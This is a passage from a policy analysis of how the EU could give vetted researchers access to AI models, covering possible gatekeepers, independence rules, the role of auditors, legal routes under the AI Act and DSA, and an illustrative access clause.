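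The company would write the inventory itself and could leave out anything embarrassing. The AI Office could check for omissions by comparing the inventory with the tests mentioned in the company's Model Reports, which it receives unredacted. Some entries, such as those on unreleased models, would be too sensitive to publish, so the vetting body should hold a fuller version. Research teams would still have to find out some things by trying, such as which layer holds the signal they are looking for.

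The clause should allow a short exploratory stage, with a small computing budget and no personal data, after which researchers can adjust their request without applying again. Otherwise, researchers will request all the access they might need, and the vetting body will refuse them for asking for too much.

### Four possible gatekeepers

| Gatekeeper | Expertise | Independence | Capacity | Conflict of role |
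|---|---|---|---|---|
| National coordinators | Platform data and privacy | Required by the DSA, uneven in practice | Most cases fall to Ireland | Small, because the Commission enforces access |
| AI Office | Oversight of AI models | Part of the Commission | Already busy enforcing the AI Act | Would choose who may check its own work |
| Scientific panel | 60 experts, mostly academics | Members serve in a personal capacity | Members have other jobs | Members may want access themselves or know the applicants |
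| New intermediary | Could recruit for the task | Depends on who pays | None until somebody sets it up | Small, if it neither enforces the law nor does research |

The coordinators' main advantage is that they already exist and have had a year's practice. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, has a dedicated team that includes academics. But its experience is with platform data, and for AI models it would have to decide whether a study needs gradients or whether token probabilities would be enough. Keeping the DSA's rule on establishment would also send many AI cases to Ireland, where OpenAI, Google and Meta have their EU seats. Other countries' coordinators could help with a first assessment, but not all have the staff. Seiling and colleagues cite a 2024 count in which Germany's coordinator had filled 48 of about 71 posts.

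The AI Office looks like the natural choice on technical grounds because it is the only one of the four that can already demand a model's weights. But good research may show that the Office was wrong. Suppose it has accepted a company's claim that a new model poses no unacceptable risk of manipulating voters, and a university wants to test that claim. The Office could sincerely consider the question settled and reject the project. It might also delay an application while it investigates the provider, which is when outside evidence would be most useful. It has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Politics could interfere too. The Office is part of the Commission, which negotiates the EU's trade agreements, and Pierri and colleagues mention tariff threats aimed at the EU's digital rules.

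The scientific panel has the knowledge to judge experiments, and the work would be manageable. At the DSA's rate so far, the panel would receive around 90 applications a year, and if three members read each one, every member would read four or five. Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because the field is small and the panel's academics are likely applicants. The panel's formal role is to advise the Office, not to issue orders to companies. It would therefore make a good pool of reviewers, provided that members stay out of decisions about colleagues, rivals and any provider to which they have applied.

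CDT Europe wanted an independent intermediary for the DSA, with its own legal personality and annual budget. It would advise on vetting, assess whether researchers and platforms comply, and check that coordinators decide consistently. It could also help with periodic reviews, in which a second coordinator judges a random sample of applications without relying on the first one's decisions. These reviews would be worth copying for AI, where there is no settled standard yet for a reasonable decision.

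The intermediary's weak point is its funding. Albert and Leerssen report that major platforms withdrew their commitments to help develop such a body under the EU's code on disinformation. An AI intermediary should not depend on voluntary contributions from companies that may object to its decisions. Funding from the EU budget or a compulsory levy on providers would be safer.

In the best arrangement, an independent intermediary would assess applications, with members of the scientific panel as reviewers, and the AI Office would issue and enforce the binding order. The Office could depart from the intermediary's recommendation only on legal or security grounds, and would have to publish its reasons. The DSA already separates these roles, since coordinators vet researchers while the Commission penalises platforms that refuse them. This arrangement would require another institution, and its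 first year would probably be slow. If the EU will not fund one, the coordinators would be the second-best choice, with the panel's help on technical questions. Having the AI Office both choose the researchers and supervise the companies would be quicker to set up, but its refusals would be hard to trust.

### Which ties to AI companies should disqualify a researcher

Article 40(8) requires researchers to be independent from commercial interests. Few people who study platforms have worked for one, but in AI safety it is much harder to separate companies from their critics. Anthropic's staff co-wrote many of the leading experiments on hidden objectives. Apollo Research tests models for the companies it also writes about. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to work at OpenAI. AI companies also give academics free credits, and Coimisiún na Meán requires applicants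 to disclose non-monetary help, such as equipment, as funding.

A strict test excluding anyone with such a tie would rule out many of the people who know how to do the work, as well as the former employees whose knowledge helps outsiders work out what to request. But a loose test would let companies choose their critics through grants. Pierri and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's and Instagram's role in the 2020 US election, on which Meta worked with about two dozen prominent researchers. A later analysis found that the study had made the platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are, because it did not disclose temporary changes Meta had made to its algorithms.

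The test should depend on what the researcher stands to gain or lose from the result, and on who controls the publication. The rules could look like this:

| Tie | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Employment by, or shares in, the provider or a competitor | Exclude |
| Either company pays for this project | Exclude, unless an independent fund chooses the projects |
| Free credits or computing | Allow and publish |
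| Employment by the provider that ended less than a year ago | Exclude from work on that provider's models |
| Earlier employment | Allow and publish, unless an agreement forbids criticism of the company |
| Past paid testing for the provider | Allow and publish, but not for a study of the same model |

Shares need particular attention because former employees may keep them for years after leaving. A researcher whose savings depend on a company's value is less independent than one who received €5,000 in credits from it. Competitors belong in the table because a rival's employee could use the access to copy a model or embarrass its maker.

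The one-year limit resembles the one the Commission considers for its own experts, and some flexibility would help here too. An expert with a conflict could advise a team on method without seeing the model or the data, so the whole application would not fail because of one person's past.

### NGOs, journalists and researchers outside the EU

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) made up 12 percent of respondents to the Irish survey. Albert and Leerssen report that some NGOs depend on one project grant after another and find it difficult to plan for such a long procedure. Security requirements are another hurdle, since only 39 percent of all respondents, most of whom work at universities, had access to a secure processing environment. Lacking one would matter less for research on AI models, because the analysis would mostly run on the provider's machines or a neutral host's. An NGO would need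 a good research plan and a trustworthy team, but not its own secure server.

Journalists generally have to rely on Article 40(12), which covers public data. In its decision on X, the Commission confirmed that platforms may not refuse researchers this data merely because they lack an affiliation, or charge them for it. A similar two-level rule would suit AI. Journalists and independent researchers who meet basic conditions could query a fixed version of a public model at research volume and see its token probabilities. Only vetted teams, which a journalist could join through a university, would get conversation records, model internals and versions without safeguards.

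The intermediary could keep a register, valid for every provider, of people who qualify for the first level. Reporters would then not have to persuade each company separately, and companies would not have to judge people who may be about to criticise them.

The decision on X also went against the company for turning away researchers outside the EU. Marsh and Seiling add that a study may use worldwide data if it contributes to understanding risks in the EU. In the Irish survey, 27 percent of respondents worked outside the EU. Excluding researchers outside the EU would be a greater loss for AI than for social media, since much of the expertise on the most advanced models is in the United States and the United Kingdom. The link to the EU is also easier to show for AI, because a Brazilian team that finds a bias in a model has usually found one that affects European users of the same model.

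Law enforcement agencies, and anyone who works on their behalf, should not qualify as researchers. CDT Europe wants this exclusion too, though it was thinking of social media posts. Private conversations with a chatbot would tempt the police far more, and users would have good reason to object if the police could use a research right to get around the need for a search warrant.

### Researchers and accredited auditors

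*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside professional auditors, commercial or non-profit, check whether a company's statements about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet set standards. They would have much more access than a research team does, and could examine governance records and the allocation of computing power and interview staff. Their audits would also cover the whole company and models it uses only internally.

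The paper defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on what the company says about itself. At Level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the paper describes Levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a public-interest body modelled on the US regulator of accounting firms would supervise them.

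The DSA already requires annual audits of the largest platforms, which provide some evidence of what auditors can achieve. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the audit of Pornhub, which again refused to introduce age checks across its site. The auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons and rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. A company can therefore fail an audit it pays for, but failing the previous year had not led Pornhub to introduce the checks. Scott and Jahangir caution that the risk and audit reports do not establish whether a service keeps its users safe.

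Their article also gives an example of what an audit can miss. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether that was all the AI-generated material on the platform. An auditor can check that the figure is correct, but finding out how many videos TikTok missed requires research on a sample of unlabelled videos. Similarly, auditors can confirm that an AI company's filters blocked as many dangerous requests as the company claims, while researchers can measure how many got through.

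Auditors would find things that researchers could not. A university team should not be reading board minutes or questioning security staff, so it would not discover that managers had overruled a safety test or that too many employees could copy the weights. Auditors also have to cover a full checklist every year, including dull risks that researchers may leave unexamined for years because studying them would not attract grants or produce an interesting paper.

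But auditors need a standard to audit against, and many harms don't have one. Auditors couldn't have checked chatbots for reinforcing delusions until someone had studied the conversations and described the pattern. Researchers can also explain why a model behaves as it does, publish their methods and disagree with one another, while an audit normally produces one report, and the public may see only a summary of it.

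Both groups have problems with independence. The paper recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods when they move to or from the industry, and use contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. It also calls for experiments with other ways of paying auditors, because an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to go easy on it. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits, but these precautions would mostly place more demands on auditors.

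Researchers should keep their access even after an auditor has examined a model. Otherwise, a provider could buy one favourable audit and use it to refuse every academic with inconvenient questions. The clause should also let vetted researchers request the full audit report, under the same confidentiality rules as other internal documents, so that they can test the auditor's conclusions as well as the company's.

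## Legal routes and proposals for a researcher-access clause

A body that vets researchers needs legal authority to order a company to open its models, and no EU law provides that authority yet. The Commission could widen researchers' access somewhat on its own, but an enforceable right to study models from the inside would need a vote in the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The table lists the possible routes, starting with those that need the least legislative work.

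| Route | Who has to agree | The most it could deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Designate more AI services under the DSA | The Commission | Records from chatbots with at least 45 million users |
| Revise the Code of Practice | The AI Office and every company that signs | Fairer selection of outside evaluators and deeper access for them |
| Send researchers' questions through the scientific panel or appointed experts | The Commission, and for a panel request also a third of the panel | Studies of a few models on questions the Commission accepts |
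| Adopt a delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | More detail on duties that already exist |
| Adopt an implementing act | The Commission and a committee of member states | Uniform procedures for duties that already exist |
| Amend the AI Act | The Commission to propose, Parliament and the Council to adopt | A full right against model providers |
| Amend the DSA | The same three institutions | The same, or a clearer right against designated chatbots |

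### More designations under the DSA

The Commission can designate another chatbot with web search once it passes 45 million monthly users, and researchers can then request the same kinds of records as from ChatGPT. If a company has built its chatbot into a service that is already designated, researchers can request data now. Mozilla reports that by August 2024, AlgorithmWatch and another non-profit, AI Forensics, had asked Microsoft under Article 40(4) for data on how the public uses Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. This was about a year before the Commission adopted the detailed rules for such requests.

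Two earlier proposals relied on this route, and the ChatGPT designation has made much of both out of date. In a 2023 paper, Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the agency AWO, set out options for bringing ChatGPT under the DSA. They argued, among other things, that ChatGPT was about to gain web access and would then meet the DSA's definition of a search engine. The Commission has now classified it as one. Vermeulen and Lemoine still consider it an open question whether the chat function could ever be designated separately.

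Pierri and colleagues argued more broadly in 2025 that large language models such as ChatGPT meet all the DSA's criteria, because they are intermediary services with millions of EU users and can cause systemic risks. The designation supports this claim for ChatGPT, which is a service, but not for language models in general. A model that a bank rents through an API has no users of its own to count, and "millions" of users may still be far below the 45 million threshold. Pierri and colleagues called the treatment of language models a "regulatory blind spot", and that description still applies to models inside other companies' products.

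The Commission cannot bring in smaller chatbots by lowering the threshold, because the DSA lets it adjust the figure only when the EU's population changes.

### A stronger Code of Practice

The AI Office could organise a revision of the Code that requires companies to answer researchers' applications by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal. The revised Code could also extend the list of internals, which now applies to tests before release, to researchers who apply afterwards. Most usefully, signatories could agree to let an independent body choose the researchers. Mozilla recommended a similar "independently mediated" access programme in 2024, but addressed it to policymakers because it expected its most ambitious proposals to need their intervention.

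Companies sign the Code voluntarily, so any demanding addition may lead some to refuse to sign or to withdraw. Meta has not signed even the present version, and the AI Act lets companies show compliance in other ways. The clause would also cover a limited range of research, since the Code could hardly require a company to admit a team studying bias in hiring unless that bias counted as a systemic risk.

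### Sending questions through the panel or appointed experts

The Commission could give some researchers access to a model's internals without new legislation. It could invite universities to propose evaluations, select a few each year and appoint the people who proposed them as its independent experts under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. A team studying why a model favours one political party, for example, could then examine the model's activations under an order backed by fines.

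The Commission would still control the study and its publication. It would have to choose proposals carefully, because a provider could challenge an order whose real purpose was academic research. Proposals linked to a suspected breach or a serious danger would be safe from such a challenge, but a replication of somebody else's study probably would not be.

### Why secondary legislation cannot create the right

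The Commission adopts two kinds of secondary legislation. A delegated act supplements or amends a law, and Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union confines it to "non-essential elements". An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying a law. The Commission can adopt either kind only if the law grants it the power to do so, and only within the limits of that power.

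In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled EU rules on the surveillance of sea borders, which the Council had adopted as a supplement to an existing law. The rules gave border guards powers over people on ships. The Court held that granting these powers involved political choices and interfered with fundamental rights, so it was an essential matter that the legislature had to decide. A duty to open confidential models to private researchers would very likely count as essential by the same reasoning, because it would affect trade secrets and, where it covered conversations, users' privacy.

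The Commission could write detailed rules on data access under Article 40 of the DSA in 2025 because Parliament and the Council had already created the right of access in paragraph 4 and had told the Commission in paragraph 13 to settle the technical conditions. The AI Act contains neither provision. The powers it delegates to the Commission over general-purpose models cover the threshold and criteria for systemic risk and the contents of providers' documentation. The Commission could use these powers to make providers document every model version and internal test, but the documents would go to the AI Office and not to researchers.

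As adopted in 2024, Article 56 of the AI Act also let the Commission extend a code of practice to the whole industry through an implementing act. Whether that power survived the 2026 amendments needs checking. Even if it did, extending the Code would only bind companies such as Meta to its existing arrangement, in which the provider picks the evaluators.

This limit matters for the most detailed academic proposal, *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024). The paper calls for both amendments to the AI Act and delegated acts to provide access to data and models, but only the amendments could do that. It also calls for the DSA's delegated regulation to define vetted researchers broadly enough to include NGOs and investigative journalists. The Commission could not have gone that far, because Article 40(8) of the DSA requires researchers to belong to a research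 organisation, which rules out most journalists.

A revised delegated regulation under the DSA could still widen researchers' access to ChatGPT. The Commission could add system prompts and pre-release test results to its list of examples, and state that stored weights count as data which researchers may analyse in a secure environment. It would have a weaker legal basis for ordering OpenAI to compute new activations or fine-tune a model, because Article 40(4) refers only to access to data. The regulation could not impose obligations on a provider without a designated service.

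### Amending the AI Act

In October 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a civil society research body, published *An EU AI Act that works for people and society*. It urged negotiators to make developers and deployers offer vetted researchers access "as included in the EU Digital Services Act". It also called for legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and early access for regulators and vetted researchers. It did not draft a clause or say who should vet researchers. The final Act does not include a right of access for vetted researchers.

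Hartmann and colleagues took up the idea after the Act's text was settled and proposed two levels of access. Researchers should at least be able to query a model, preferably without vetting, and vetted researchers should get more access. The case for the lower level rests on what outsiders have already achieved with it. *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial face-analysis software, relied on no more access than a paying customer has, and after its publication several products became more accurate for Black women. Reporters at Bloomberg generated 5,100 images with the image model Stable Diffusion and showed that it exaggerated stereotypes.

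Hartmann and colleagues also describe a part of the AI Act that weakens one objection to deeper access. Certain high-risk AI systems need approval from a "notified body", an outside organisation authorised by a public authority to assess products. Providers must give it full access to their training and test data, and on request it can examine the trained model and its parameters. The Act therefore already lets people who work for neither the provider nor a regulator look inside a model. Because a notified body checks a product against legal requirements and keeps what it learns confidential, the comparison is a weaker argument for letting researchers publish their findings than for giving them access.

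Hartmann and colleagues want access "at least for high-risk systems", a category the AI Act defines mainly by use, such as recruitment or policing. A right limited to that category would give researchers access to a product that screens CVs, but might not cover the general-purpose model inside it. The right could also start late. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

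The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed these dates, was the first real opportunity to add a right of access for researchers. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Slovenia's communications regulator (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Parliament's summary of the final text does not list researcher access.

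There is no known amendment to create such a right, either from the original negotiations or from those on the omnibus. One could still exist among the proposals that failed. Members of two committees had tabled at least 317 amendments by mid-February, judging by the numbering in the European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026).

The omnibus changed some rules that matter for a future researcher-access clause. It allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect bias, according to Mondaq's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act*, which mentions no similar permission for outside researchers. It also makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines, and many systems whose developer also made the underlying model. In supervising these systems, the AI Office can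 inspect companies remotely or on site. A single authority could therefore enforce researcher access to both a model and its developer's chatbot. A companion app built on another company's model may still fall under a national authority, so a clause covering such apps has to specify who enforces it.

The omnibus went from proposal to law in eight months, which is fast for the EU. A researcher-access clause would probably take longer, because it would add a duty for companies, whereas the omnibus postponed duties and reduced paperwork, which companies had reason to welcome. Parliament also cannot start the process alone. It can ask the Commission for a bill or amend one the Commission has already proposed.

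The other omnibus, on data, is poorly suited to adding a researcher-access clause. The draft that the Council of the European Union (2026) discussed in June would amend neither the DSA nor the AI Act. However, it would repeal the Data Governance Act, from which the DSA's delegated regulation takes its definition of a secure processing environment, so a clause for AI models should define that term itself.

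That omnibus also shows the Commission leaning toward less access for researchers. Under the Data Act, researchers can obtain company data only through a public body that has an "exceptional need" for it. The Commission proposed to limit this to emergencies and to let companies object even then (Wyber, 2025, *What the EU’s Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers*). Wyber, who works for the international federation of library associations, also notes that the Commission had asked for evidence on its digital laws as a whole. That exercise could produce another bill. The AI Act's general review is not due until August 2029.

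### Amending the DSA

Parliament and the Council could instead add model providers to Article 40. Researchers could keep using the procedure and portal they have begun to learn, and the definition of risk already covers hiring bias and harm to minors. But the DSA regulates intermediary services, and Article 40 depends on the DSA's other provisions. Article 40 refers to the risks a platform must assess under Article 34, and a company that only sells a model has no duty to make that assessment. Ireland's media regulator would also have to rule on many of the requests.

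A narrower amendment would suit the DSA better. It could state that a designated chatbot's "related systems" include the model and the chat function, and that "data" includes the results of computations run for a researcher. These two additions would settle most of the doubtful requests in the election study. The Commission's review of the DSA, due by 17 November 2027, would be a natural time to propose the amendment.

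If the Commission reopens Article 40, others can amend it too, and large platforms would have a chance to narrow a right they have resisted from the start. The proposal on the Data Act shows that a revision can leave researchers worse off. It is safer to add a right of access against model providers to the AI Act and leave Article 40 alone unless the Commission reopens the DSA for other reasons.

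### The case against a new right

Companies would object first to the cost. The earlier estimate for a secure system shared by 40 projects was about €420,000 a year in computing. If a provider also needed ten engineers and reviewers at an assumed €150,000 each, the total would be about €1.9 million a year. That is negligible for Google, but for a small developer that has spent €20 million on training a model, it is almost a tenth of that sum every year. The cost is a good reason to let smaller providers use a shared host and to limit the free computing they owe. It is a weaker reason to reject a right of access altogether, since at the DSA's present rate of about 90 applications a year, twelve developers would receive seven or eight each on average.

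A second objection is that the Commission can already evaluate these models, and can now inspect many of the systems built on them. Providers also face outside evaluators under the Code, so a new right would add one more group asking similar questions. Some duplication is certain, and a provider should be allowed to give all these groups access through the same technical system. But official scrutiny can miss what outsiders find. Hartmann and colleagues cite Wirecard, a German payments company where several audits missed fraud that journalists later exposed. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that outside researchers have different incentives and expertise from developers, regulators and auditors.

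In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, some platforms proposed an alternative in which researchers state their hypotheses and the platforms run the tests. This would reduce both the cost and the security risk. Researchers tried something similar in their joint study with Meta on the 2020 US election. The study's official independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission" and concluded that regulation allowing independent research was indispensable. Researchers' dependence on the company would be a bigger problem for AI models, because a company that knows the hypothesis can choose the model version, prompts and settings most likely to refute it.

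Security is the strongest objection to the deepest access. Secure environments and download limits would make theft through a research project difficult, but they cannot stop a researcher from remembering dangerous information in a model's answers. Legislators who find that risk too high could reserve research on biological and chemical weapons risks for the Commission's own experts and still open everything else to vetted researchers.

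Friction with the United States is harder to address. Besides the tariff threats, Pierri and colleagues describe campaigns that present the DSA as censorship. Most leading providers are American, and the US government has already delayed the EU's access to one model. A provider could also respond to a new duty by releasing models later in Europe. Legislators can reduce this friction, but not remove it, by applying the same rules to Mistral and Alibaba as to OpenAI, and by accepting that a provider cannot hand over what US law forbids it to export. But the Commission fined X and designated ChatGPT despite the same pressure, so the friction does not rule out new duties for American companies.

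Some critics of the technology industry also have doubts about outside audits. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the AI Now Institute argues that these audits shift responsibility from companies to researchers and affected communities, who lack the resources for it. Hartmann and colleagues agree that such audits need funding and can only supplement other forms of oversight. A clause should expressly keep providers responsible for their own testing, whatever outsiders do or do not find.

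### An illustrative clause

The text below illustrates a possible new article in the AI Act, to follow Article 92. No one has formally proposed it, and its deadlines and threshold of five million users are suggestions.

1. A provider shall give researchers access to a general-purpose AI model if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations or the Commission has designated it because of its reach. This applies to models on the EU market and to models that the provider's staff use for work other than developing and testing them. A company whose chatbot runs on any general-purpose AI model and has at least five million monthly users in the EU shall give access to the conversation records it holds. Nobody has to supply what they have already published.
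2. The research shall contribute to understanding one of the following harms in the EU, or to assessing measures against it: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being; gender-based violence; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.
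3. Registered researchers may query a fixed version of a public model at research volume and receive token probabilities. Vetted researchers may also obtain, as far as their project requires, conversation records, versions without safeguards, activations, gradients, fine-tuning, searches of the training data, internal test reports, and use of the weights in a secure environment. The provider shall run the necessary computations or let the researchers run them, including where the result does not yet exist. It shall publish an inventory of its models, logs, tests and research tools, and keep any version named in an application available until the project ends.
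4. An independent body shall keep the register, assess applications for vetted access with reviewers from the scientific panel, and make a recommendation within 30 working days. The AI Office shall then issue a binding order within 10 working days. It may depart from the recommendation only on legal or security grounds and shall publish its reasons.
5. Within 15 days, the provider may ask the AI Office to amend the order if access would seriously endanger its security, its trade secrets or public safety, or if the law of another country forbids it. The provider shall propose an alternative that still allows the approved analysis. The AI Office shall decide within another 15 days. The provider shall not alter the model's answers to researchers or obstruct their work by technical means.
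6. Researchers shall publish their results free of charge within a reasonable time. The provider may review them for up to 30 working days and object to specific passages, and the independent body shall decide on each objection. The provider shall take no legal or technical action against researchers who comply with the order.
7. The provider shall pay for the access system and for a fixed amount of computing per project. Researchers shall pay the actual cost of anything more. A levy on providers shall fund the independent body.
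8. The Commission may fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It may add a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover from the first missed deadline, and order the provider to keep a model running during a dispute.

The next table shows where each element comes from. The column for Article 40 includes the delegated regulation that sets out its details.

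| Element | Copied from Article 40 | Borrowed from Regulation 2026/1755 | New to a researcher right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty holder | Nothing | Nothing | Tests of computing power and reach, taken from the AI Act; the duty on smaller chatbots |
| 2. Purpose | Research on risks and on measures against them | Nothing | One list that combines the DSA's harms with the Code's |
| 3. Tiers of access | The necessity condition, secure environments, a published catalogue | Access to weights and to the model's state while it runs | The duty to compute new results; explicit fine-tuning; keeping old versions |
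| 4. Gatekeeper | The conditions for vetted researchers | Factors for judging independence | The independent body and the register |
| 5. Refusal grounds | The 15-day procedure, the grounds of security and trade secrets, the duty to offer an alternative | The ban on technical obstruction | The grounds of public safety and foreign law; the ban on altered answers |
| 6. Publication | The duty to publish free of charge | Nothing | A review period and legal protection, both adapted from the Code |
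| 7. Costs | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| 8. Penalties | Nothing | Nothing | The AI Act's fines and the DSA's daily penalties, applied to researcher access |

The levy in paragraph 7 has a precedent in medicines regulation. The European Medicines Agency gets about 80 percent of its funding from the companies it regulates, a figure the Ada Lovelace Institute cited when it proposed a compulsory fee to finance the AI Office. The daily penalty would matter more than the fine in a dispute over timing. A provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion takes in about €27 million a day, so each day of delay could cost it almost €1.4 million.

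If the negotiators had to give up a provision, dropping the rule on internal models would do the least damage, because most of the research discussed here concerns models that people already use. Dropping the duty to compute new results would do the most damage, because researchers would then have a right only to documents and logs.

Under this clause, the team studying election answers would wait at most eight weeks for an order, and about four more if the provider objected, whereas it could wait seven months under the DSA. The provider would also have to preserve the model from the day the team named it in an application, so the team could still examine the version that voters had used.
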